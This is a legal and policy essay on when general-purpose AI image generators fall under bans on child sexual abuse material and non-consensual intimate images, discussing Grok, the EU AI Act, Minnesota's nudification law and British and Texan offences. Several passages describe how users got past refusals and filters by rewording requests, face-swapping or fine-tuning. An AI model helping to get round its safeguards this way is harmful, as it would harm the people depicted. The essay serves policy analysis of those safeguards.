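# When a general-purpose AI model counts as a system that produces forbidden content

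## Why a model that refuses can still produce forbidden content

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, drawing pictures and editing photographs, and companies can build it into many products. Developers usually train such a model to refuse some requests, such as those for sexual images of children, nude pictures of real people who never agreed to them, or instructions for building weapons. But a user may find wording that gets past the refusals, and someone with enough access can train the model further until it hardly refuses at all. This has become a legal problem because legislators have begun to ban AI systems based on what they produce. Since 2 December 2026, a European Union ban has applied to systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate material, and providers need to know whether the ban covers a model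 that nearly always refuses.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a well-documented case. In late December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let users of the social network X edit posted pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress people in photographs. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. In mid-January X announced technical measures against edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Grok stopped fulfilling plain requests like "put her in a bikini", but Peters (2026) reported in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* that journalists at The Verge could still get such pictures from the Grok app with a free account. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still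 undresses men* (2026), the fixes stopped the more obvious requests, but creative wording got round them.

In early March, lawyers for xAI and X wrote to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse, that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permits non-consensual intimate images of real people. On 9 March, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man and got Grok to make a video of him undressing. In its *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), the Amsterdam District Court found that this gave reasonable grounds to doubt the safeguards and granted the injunctions Offlimits had asked for.

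A smaller test shows more clearly that a refusal can depend on how the user words the request. In October 2026 the Guardian gave several chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. Google's Gemini at first refused, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without their consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). The journalist then asked Gemini to make the woman look more "western", and it returned a picture of her with her hair uncovered. The test doesn't measure how often Gemini makes illegal images, because the woman did not exist and a picture of uncovered hair breaks no law discussed here.

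OpenAI's products have had the same problem. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, relayed a WIRED report that users traded prompts for turning photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures with OpenAI's and Google's chatbots. Researchers at the AI security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce nude deepfakes of real people by swapping in their faces. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, and the researchers then showed the BBC a new image they had made with a different method.

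### Models and systems, providers and deployers

A model is a large set of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model as a function, x = M(p, z), where M takes a text prompt p and random noise z and returns an image x. The function's inputs do not include who is asking or whether the person in the picture agreed.

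An AI system is the product people use. It consists of one or more models, along with filters, an interface and rules of use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) illustrates how much these additions matter. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts written to produce images against its policy. Among the prompts for sexual content, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two image models tested, returned an acceptable picture for only 10.4 per cent. Blocks elsewhere in the system stopped 89.1 per cent, and about half a per cent ended in a forbidden image that the user would have seen. For hateful content the proportions were nearly reversed, with acceptable pictures in 87.7 per cent of cases. Someone who had the model without its filters would therefore have a very different product, above all for sexual images.

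The same model can also be part of several systems with different protections. Grok was available inside X, on a website and as a separate app, and the Amsterdam District Court remarked that xAI's January measures covered X and the website but apparently not the app.

EU law assigns duties to people and companies according to their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. If a small firm builds a photo editor on another company's model and sells it under its own brand, the firm is the provider of the editor, and an advertising agency that uses the editor is a deployer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that contains the ban, covers both roles. Providers are responsible for what they put on the market,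 while deployers are responsible only for using a system to make the forbidden material.

### Why the ability comes with generality

It is hard for a developer to leave the forbidden ability out of an image model, because models combine things that they learned separately. US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Creţu and colleagues point out that this definition joins two concepts, and that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine them without ever having seen CSAM. The same reasoning applies to non-consensual intimate images, because a model that can draw naked bodies and keep a face recognisable from one picture to the next has the abilities needed to produce them.

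The obvious remedy is to remove one of the two concepts from the training data, and several large companies have pledged to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested how well such filtering works. For legal and ethical reasons they used a harmless stand-in for CSAM, a child wearing glasses, and trained image models from scratch after trying to filter all children out of the data. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding the children. The best method found 94 per cent of them, so it would miss millions in a dataset of billions of pictures. The filtered models were only slightly harder to misuse. At most 12 prompts were enough to get a child with glasses with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. The finding that a concept survives imperfect filtering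 probably applies to CSAM too, but the number 12 should not be carried over, because glasses are a common and innocent object and the models were small by present standards.

Filtering also made the models worse at generating playgrounds, and at generating young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". An earlier group removed all people from the training data, and prompting then produced no people. That prevents the abuse, but few customers would want an image generator that cannot draw people. The European Union's legislators seem to have accepted this, since they state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, video or audio.

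Unlike data filtering, refusal training starts with a finished model. The developer shows it many examples of forbidden requests with a refusal as the right answer, and adjusts the parameters so that refusals become more likely. This changes what the model tends to do much more than what it is able to do. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked leading text models to argue for things like radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, an improvement on their predecessors, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, and no trick was needed. The newer GPT and Claude models can still write persuasively, but their developers have changed when they do it.

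A model that tends to refuse still has some probability of producing the forbidden output, and a user can try more than once. If a prompt has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in 300 tries is about 95 per cent.

### The layers of safeguards

No single measure cleanly removes a model's ability to produce forbidden content, so providers combine several. These apply at different stages, from when the model is built to the weeks after an image appears.

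Developers first clean the training data. They search it for illegal or unwanted material, for instance by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known CSAM, and delete what they find. This cleaning has a mixed record. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out the images that scored highest on an automatic measure of explicitness, but other researchers later showed that the models could still generate explicit content.

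Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned its general skills. They then add measures that don't change its parameters. A prompt filter is a separate program, often a second AI model, that checks the request and any uploaded picture before generation starts. In OpenAI's image system, a language model first checks the request against the company's policy. Another model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks everything that goes into the generator. This safety model is also the output filter, which checks the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the rules.

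The last layer is account monitoring, which detects patterns of use over time. OpenAI uses automatic detection and human reviewers to find users who seek help with biological weapons, and suspends some of them. X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, partly so that it could hold abusers accountable.

The first of two main ways to defeat these layers is a jailbreak, an input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should block, without any change to the model. It acts on the refusal training and the prompt filter, but the resulting picture must still get past the output filter. Mindgard found a jailbreak that never explicitly asked for sexual or violent images, which leaves little for a prompt filter to detect. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that it worked first on ChatGPT and then on Grok. *RISE* (2026),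 an automated search for jailbreaks, found violations, confirmed by human reviewers, in four categories other than nudity on three commercial image generators.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Artists and companies use it to teach a model a style or a product, but because it changes the model's parameters, it can also remove refusals or restore a concept that data cleaning took out. When Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children, the protection, measured by the number of prompts needed, almost disappeared. Fine-tuning could restore the concept even where the filtering had been perfect. Teaching a model one person's likeness takes 3 to 10 photographs, which may be ordinary ones, and usually less than an hour on a small graphics processor.

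How many of the safeguards an attacker faces depends on where the model runs. A closed model stays on the provider's computers. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model there, but they can still apply their filters and monitoring to the fine-tuned version. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model. The downloader can leave out the filters, which are separate programs, and has no account for the provider to monitor.

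| Layer | Effect of a jailbreak | Effect of fine-tuning | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Can combine concepts that remain | Can restore missing concepts | Remains, but the user can undo it |
| Refusal training | Main target | Can remove it | Remains, but the user can undo it |
| Prompt filter | Must slip past it | None | Gone, unless the user adds one |
| Output filter | Picture must slip past it | None | Gone, unless the user adds one |
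| Account monitoring | Risks later detection | None | Gone |

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight models. They consider an open-weight model secure only if adapting it takes about as much effort as training a new one.

### Kinds of forbidden content

Forbidden content is output that a law bars a system from producing, and the laws differ by type of content. Child sexual abuse material is the simplest case in one respect, because consent is irrelevant. The EU ban also covers wholly synthetic material, with exceptions for activities such as police work and testing systems for compliance. Countries still disagree about drawings and other fictional depictions.

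The same intimate picture may be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person in it consented, and an output filter cannot tell that from the picture. Even when told that the person did not consent, a system may still make the picture. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which a reporter told Grok that a colleague did not consent to a bikini picture, and Grok made it anyway. The EU ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Most bikini edits therefore fall outside it, and so does removing a woman's hijab, even though she may feel it as a violation.

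Weapons instructions don't have to depict anyone, and their danger depends on how much they add to what a reader could already do. Testers have obtained such instructions from ChatGPT. In AI Now's *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*, the institute's co-executive director, Sarah Meyers West, argued that this shows the need for robust testing before release. The EU ban does not cover such instructions. Bans on political speech vary most from country to country. China's rules for generative AI forbid output that incites subversion of state power, which includes much speech that American law protects, so the same model may refuse too little in one country and far too much in another.

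In the Dutch case, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and that a court should not penalise it for what malicious users do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). It is very likely true that no provider can stop all abuse. The court nevertheless held that xAI and X must prevent unlawful output even though other people write the prompts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). The question is when the law should treat a general-purpose model that people can talk or retrain into making forbidden content as a system that produces it, and how much resistance to such misuse should count as compliance, between a refusal that fails when the prompt is reworded and a guarantee that no provider can give.

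## Judging a tool by its purpose, its capability or its safeguards

A law on tools that have both lawful and unlawful uses needs a rule for deciding which of them to forbid. Three rules are common:

- Under a purpose test, a tool is illegal if someone made, adapted or supplied it in order to produce forbidden content.
- Under a capability test, a tool is illegal if a user can produce forbidden content with it.
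- Under a safeguards test, a tool is illegal if a user can produce forbidden content with it and the provider has not done enough to prevent that.

A dedicated undressing app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, normally fails all three tests. Its developer built it to do this, it works, and few such apps have serious safeguards. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites a study in which fewer than half of these apps asked whether the person in the picture had consented.

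A general image generator, such as the one in ChatGPT or Grok, passes a purpose test, because its developer built it to draw nearly anything people ask for. It fails a capability test, because it can produce realistic nudes of real people. Its result under a safeguards test depends on the provider's refusal training, filters and monitoring.

A photo editor with ordinary manual tools also passes a purpose test and fails a capability test, since a patient user can paste a face onto a naked body. It is less clear what a safeguards test would require of its maker. The program runs on the user's own computer, where the maker can't see what the user does with it, and the work takes time and skill, which limits how many such pictures anyone produces. A court would probably find that the maker didn't need to add any safeguards. But if the editor can fill in part of a photograph from a written prompt,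 it contains an image generator, and the court should judge that function as one.

### Purpose tests in Britain and Texas

Britain's new offence on AI tools for child sexual abuse uses a purpose test. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" sexual abuse images of children, or for helping to create them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offence may not be in force yet. In late August 2026 the official text of Part 5 of the Act, *Sexual offences and offenders*, still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning it had not taken effect.

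Parliament could have written "capable of creating", which would have covered almost every image model that can draw people. The wording it chose instead requires a court to look at the tool's history. Someone who fine-tunes a general model on abuse images has adapted it for the forbidden use, and anyone who keeps a copy possesses an illegal generator. People who test such models therefore need legal protection. The company that released the original model has probably committed no offence, even if it knew that people were adapting it this way.

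The maker of an app for undressing adults could argue that nobody meant it for pictures of children. The Act has a separate offence, *Purported intimate image generators*, for people who make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of intimate images. A supplier violates section 72 only if somebody made or adapted the thing for abuse images, but the intimate-image offence seems to require only that the supplier supplies it for the forbidden use. A person who puts an ordinary image model on a website and sells it as an undressing service could then be guilty, even though nobody had changed the model.

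Texas has a much narrower purpose test. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids people to develop or distribute an AI system "with the sole intent of producing" child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes, or of helping to produce or distribute them. A company that sells a general image service has other purposes, so this provision does not apply to it, however poor its filters are. Even the seller of an undressing app could argue that it lacks this sole intent because some customers want altered pictures of themselves. The Act also protects a defendant when someone else uses the defendant's system in a forbidden way.

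### From video recorders to internet providers

The best-known American purpose test comes from copyright law. The Supreme Court developed it in three decisions about new technology, which the law firm Morgan Lewis groups together in *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

In Sony v. Universal (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony responsible for people who copied television programmes with its Betamax video recorder. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It found that most owners recorded programmes to watch them later, which was lawful. It held that selling a copying device does not make a company liable for its customers' infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". This rule also depends on what a device can do, but unlike a capability test, it protects the seller if the device has substantial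 lawful uses, even when it also has unlawful ones.

MGM v. Grokster (2005) concerned free programs for sharing files directly between users' computers. People used them mostly to copy music and films without permission, but the programs also had lawful uses, and the distributors relied on the Sony decision. The Court unanimously held that lawful uses do not protect a company whose statements or other active steps show that it distributes a product to promote infringement. The Court's evidence of this purpose included the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that had lost in court. It also included their advertising income, which rose when people shared more files, and their failure to try to develop filters. The Court added in a footnote that a missing filter would not be enough on its own to make a company liable if the product had substantial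 lawful uses.

The third decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox sells internet access. In two years it received more than 163,000 notices about customers who were infringing copyright, and a jury awarded record companies a billion dollars because Cox had kept serving such customers. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. A provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful uses,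 as another firm, Jones Day, explains in *ISPs Off the Hook*. Seven of the nine justices joined the opinion that set out this rule. The rule allows a company to keep serving people it knows to be infringers, as Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* points out.

If a court applied the Cox rule to sexual images, an undressing app would count as tailored to abuse, but a photo editor would not. The provider of a general image generator would not be liable unless it encouraged abuse. The rule may not carry over, however. Copyright cases do not stop a legislature from writing a different rule for sexual images. Also, Cox only carried data between its customers and other people, whereas an image generator makes the forbidden picture on the provider's own computers. A court might treat the provider as the picture's maker, and then it would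 not need a rule about liability for what customers do. The Amsterdam court came close to this when it held that xAI and X had to prevent unlawful output even though other people wrote the prompts.

### Minnesota's law on nudification

Minnesota's legislators wanted their bill to cover general products as well as dedicated apps. They heard from three women after a man all three knew and trusted had turned images of them and dozens of others into fake pornography. The House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

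The statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, an application, a program or another service. The owner must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" the service to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. A picture counts as nudified on two conditions:

- Someone has altered or generated it to show an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show.
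- It looks real enough to convince a reasonable viewer that the body part is that person's own.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages.

The law exempts services that require "technical skill" from the user, which it defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the output. This exemption keeps ordinary photo editors legal. The law makes no exception for providers that meant no harm, did not know of the abuse or tried to prevent it. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called this "basically strict liability", or liability without fault.

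As written, the Minnesota law applies a capability test, with an exemption for tools that are hard to use. The attorney general's office similarly told the court that the law regulates "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature". The test is not purely about capability, however, because the penalties depend on individual accesses, downloads and uses.

A provider with good safeguards could still make two arguments. The first is that it does not "allow" a use that it forbids and tries to block. But the clause against nudifying a picture on a user's behalf does not contain the word "allow", so this argument would not help a company whose own computers had made the picture. The second is that a system requires technical skill from the user if it can be made to nudify a picture only with an elaborate jailbreak. If a court agreed, the exemption would cover systems whose safeguards were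 hard enough to bypass. But the definition fits a retoucher much better than someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), written by the legislature's own analysts, describes the exemption as covering software that needs a human creator to direct and control the output.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The attorney general's office answered its objections in detail in August.

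One objection to Minnesota's law is that it covers pictures without nudity. *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the definition of intimate parts as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". An edit that puts a clothed man in swimming trunks would show his inner thighs. The state accepted this consequence and argued that a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a Speedo, whereas a clothed person whom software shows in one has not. On this reading, the law covers many swimwear edits that fall outside the EU ban.

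xAI also objected that the law has no exceptions for pictures of political, artistic, medical or other value, or for people who consent. It gave the example of a satirical picture that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. The state replied that satirists can make such a picture in Photoshop, and that an obviously unrealistic one is legal anyway. Adults who want nude pictures of themselves can take a photograph. These replies show that the law leaves other ways of making the pictures, but they concede that it bans some harmless uses of AI, including uses to which everyone in the picture has agreed.

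xAI's objection about fault matters most for the choice between tests. The company argued that strict liability would deter even companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. The state responded by pointing to xAI's own figures for 2026, which included 50,000 suspended accounts and over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects reports of CSAM. It argued that a company that can count the abuse cannot deny responsibility for it. It did not argue, as it could have, that good safeguards would protect a company from liability. The figures suggest that abuse was common and that xAI detected a good deal of it. They do not include the number of attempts xAI blocked, which a court would need to judge its safeguards.

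The two sides also disagree about what the tool is. xAI presents Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, as a general product with which, for example, kindergarten teachers can make dinosaur colouring pages. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) quotes this passage from the complaint. The state treats nudification as a separate feature with hardly any legitimate use. In the Sony case, the Supreme Court judged the video recorder as a whole, and by that approach Grok Imagine has many lawful uses. The state's one good point is that xAI admitted in a declaration that it could disable the feature selectively. However, engineers cannot remove nudification from the model as a separate part, so xAI has to rely on refusals and filters.

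The same disagreement affects how strictly a court will review the law. If the law regulates what a tool does, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to promote a substantial public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. If it regulates the content of pictures, the court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. The state argued for intermediate scrutiny and added that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because users create the images. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the clause of the statute that covers nudifying by the service itself.

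Providers might also defend themselves with Section 230, the federal law that often protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Minnesota statute leaves that protection unchanged. The state's briefs against an injunction discuss free speech but not Section 230. To use this defence, a provider would have to persuade a court that a generated picture is the user's content rather than the provider's.

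The courts have not yet decided whether the law is constitutional. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask for one (Frank, *Order*, 2026). On 4 September, he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He ruled against xAI because it had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, and he left the First Amendment question open (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He then refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026). But on 2 October,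 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted xAI an injunction that put the law on hold for now (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

### Whether a capability test would ban every general model

The main argument against capability tests has these steps:

1. A capability test forbids every tool with which a user can produce forbidden content.
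2. A general image model that can draw naked bodies and recognisable faces can produce non-consensual intimate images.
3. No known safeguard prevents this every time.
4. A capability test therefore forbids every such model, even one with excellent safeguards.
5. These models have great lawful value, so the test forbids too much.

The evidence for the claims about models and safeguards is good, at least for models that can generate pictures of people. The claim about lawful value is plausible, but xAI has done little to support it. The state complained that xAI offered no figures on how much lawful material Grok Imagine produces. According to material before the Minnesota legislature, about 65 per cent of pictures from the first eleven days of Grok's editing feature on X were sexualised. Those days were unusual, and many sexualised pictures are legal, so the figure is weak evidence about image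 generators in general.

The argument's weakest point is the word "can". If it means that someone could get a forbidden picture with enough effort, the conclusion follows. A legislature could instead forbid only tools that let an ordinary user get one easily. A well-defended generator might then be allowed, but only because of its safeguards, so the legislature would in effect be judging tools by their safeguards.

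The argument also assumes that the law removes the tool from the market. Minnesota's civil penalties work more like a price on each failure. If users in the state made 10,000 attempts in a year and one in 1,000 succeeded, ten pictures would get through, and the maximum penalty would be $5 million. A rich company might accept that and try to lower the failure rate, while a small one might leave. xAI stayed. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and that moderation of their image-editing prompts had increased by more than 10 per cent. This response is evidence against the prediction that general generators would disappear. Some of the extra moderation may have blocked lawful, harmless requests, but xAI's figure does not separate these from blocked abuse.

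### Whether a purpose test lets a careless provider escape

The argument against purpose tests runs as follows:

1. A purpose test forbids a tool only if someone made, adapted or supplied it in order to produce forbidden content.
2. A provider can release a powerful generator with weak safeguards, to save money or attract users, without wanting anyone to abuse it.
3. The provider may even know that abuse is common, because knowing about a use is different from intending it.
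4. Such a provider therefore complies with the law, however much forbidden content its users make.

Cox illustrates the difference between knowledge and intent, since 163,000 notices did not make the company liable. For image generators, the obvious example is Grok, whose users made many sexualised images although xAI's rules forbid them to nudify real people. A prosecutor could try to prove purpose from conduct, as the studios did against Grokster, and might point to Grok's "Spicy" mode. That mode is evidence that xAI wanted to offer sexual pictures, most of which are legal, but much weaker evidence that it wanted pictures of people who had not consented. Such a case would fail under the Texas rule of sole intent.

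Defenders of purpose tests can reply that other laws deal with carelessness. Offlimits obtained its injunctions in the Netherlands without having to prove that xAI had built Grok for abuse. Defenders can also argue that it is fairer to require a bad purpose before a court sends someone to prison, as the British offence allows. A purpose test can also reach a large part of the problem. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota's legislators that more than 24 million people had used nudify apps in a single month, and that sixteen nudify websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. The argument against purpose tests therefore shows only that a legislature needs more than a purpose test if it wants to reach general products.

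### Whether a safeguards test avoids both problems

A safeguards test works better here than a test of purpose or capability. A provider that blocks nearly all abuse can comply even if a jailbreak sometimes works. Letting obvious requests for forbidden content through breaks the law, even if the provider intended no abuse. The EU ban applies this test to systems whose forbidden output is foreseeable.

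A safeguards test works less well for dedicated undressing apps. The developer could add an age check and a box for users to confirm that the person pictured consented, then argue that these are adequate safeguards. A court would probably reject the argument, but it would first have to examine the measures. A purpose test makes that unnecessary, so a legislature has good reason to keep one for tools built or sold for abuse and to use a safeguards test for everything else.

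Judging a tool by its safeguards can leave some victims without compensation. If a system stops 999 of 1,000 attempts and a court considers this adequate, the person in the remaining picture has no claim against the provider. Suing the user is often not an option either, because more than half of victims do not know who made the picture, according to material that Minnesota's attorney general cited. Under Minnesota's law, the victim could sue the provider without proving fault. This is a serious argument for strict liability, though mainly where the remedy is compensation. A legislature could require every provider to compensate victims and still reserve bans and fines for providers with inadequate safeguards.

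A safeguards test is also harder to apply than a capability test, for which the picture is most of the evidence. Someone has to prove how good the filters were, and the provider has nearly all the information. In the Minnesota case, xAI said that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections", while the state described a flood of abuse. Both could be true if the system blocks most attempts but has a great many users. The Amsterdam court accepted one successfully generated video as a reason to doubt xAI's safeguards, which may be enough for an injunction but doesn't show how often the safeguards fail.

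## The EU test of foreseeable output and adequate safeguards

The EU ban combines a purpose test with a safeguards test. It is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU, such as social scoring. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament, and notes that Grok drew more public attention to sexualized deepfakes than any of the small undressing services. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that Parliament approved the amending law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57. The Council, where the member governments sit, agreed later that month. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then added point (ba), on non-consensual intimate material, and point (bb), on CSAM, to Article 5(1).

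Read alone, both points look like a capability test, because they cover any AI system "that generates or manipulates" the forbidden material. A new paragraph 1a narrows them. A provider breaks the law only if one of these rules applies:

- **Intended purpose:** producing the forbidden material is what the system is for.
- **Foreseeable output:** the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A user can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

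An authority that relies on foreseeable output has to establish every part of the rule, including that the output was foreseeable and that the safeguards were inadequate. A general image generator with adequate safeguards is therefore lawful, even though people will foreseeably try to abuse it. A program that draws floor plans is lawful without any safeguards, because nobody would expect it to produce a nude.

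### The material and the people covered

Much of the detail is in recital 12, part of the regulation's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts: the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A picture edited to put a clothed woman in an ordinary bikini shows none of these, unless the software makes the bikini transparent.

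The person depicted must also look or sound realistic, though the scene need not be. A believable nude of a politician on the surface of Mars would count, while a cartoon or a physically impossible body would not. The ban also covers audio, so a sexually explicit recording that convincingly imitates someone's voice can fall under it. Labeling a picture as AI-generated does not change whether the ban applies.

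Consent must be explicit and must relate to the generation or manipulation itself. Posting a nude photograph of oneself does not count as consent for software to make a more explicit version of it. But a new paragraph 1b exempts edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of the sexual activity shown, such as changing the background or increasing the contrast.

For CSAM, point (bb) uses the definition in a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. That definition centres on sexually explicit conduct and on depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes, so it does not include every picture that an observer would call sexualised. Unlike point (ba), point (bb) does not require the child to be identifiable.

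Deployers breach the AI Act only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that makes holiday posters using a generator with poor safeguards does not breach it, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident. An agency that bypasses good safeguards to undress a model in a photo does. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional activity, so Stanciuc goes too far in writing that anyone who uses an app for this purpose is covered. A pupil who uses an app at home to make a nude image of a classmate may well commit a crime under national law, but he is probably not a deployer. In most cases of private abuse, then, the provider is the only party that an authority can pursue under the Act.

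### Intended purpose

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This makes the rule easy to apply to an app advertised with before-and-after pictures of undressed women, because the authority can rely on the advertisement without having to measure how often the filters fail.

An app that claims to make nude pictures only of consenting adults is a harder case. Recital 12 allows for such systems, but expects the provider to distribute them in a way that enables "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". A box ticked by the user would hardly be enough, because the user is usually not the person in the picture, and a tick doesn't show what that person wants. The provider would need something from the depicted person, perhaps a live check of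 the face against the uploaded photograph. Expecting proof of consent closes much of the gap that a test of safeguards alone would leave for undressing apps with token protections. No such consent arrangement is possible for CSAM.

The providers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok do not describe their products as tools for undressing people without consent. A case against a general system will therefore nearly always depend on the foreseeable-output rule.

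### What "foreseeable" and "reproducible" mean

The AI Act already covered reasonably foreseeable misuse before the amendment. This means use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour that one can reasonably expect. Terms of service that forbid nudification are therefore a weak defence, because they show that the provider foresaw the abuse even though it did not intend it.

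Foreseeability is easy to establish for an image generator that can draw people. A system's "capabilities" are among the things that can make an output foreseeable, and a general ability to draw people includes the ability to undress them. After the events of January 2026, no provider of such a generator can plausibly claim not to have thought of this use. The condition still excludes some systems. If a developer has removed all people from the training data, and prompting then produces none, a nude of a real person is not a foreseeable result.

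"Reproducible" is harder, because the regulation contains no definition of it. The word at least seems to exclude a freak result that nobody can obtain again. Beyond that, it could have any of these meanings:

- The same prompt gives a forbidden picture again, for the same user.
- Other users can follow the same method and succeed with other photographs.
- Users who keep trying succeed at some steady rate, even if no particular prompt works twice.

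The last meaning suits image models best. They start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a provider should not escape the ban just because the failures are scattered. But this meaning is also the most demanding for providers, since nearly every system fails sometimes.

The outcome can also depend on whether a court assesses foreseeability with the safeguards on or off. If they are on, a provider could argue that its refusal training and filters make forbidden output too rare to be a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The provider would then comply without anyone assessing whether the safeguards were adequate. The word "training" in the list gives this argument some support, because refusal training is a form of training. But the rule has a separate condition about safeguards, which would be largely redundant if the court had already taken them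 into account. It is more natural to ask first what the system could foreseeably produce without its safeguards, and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Under either approach, much of the evidence would be tests of how often people get forbidden pictures from the product as supplied.

### Reasonable and adequate safeguards

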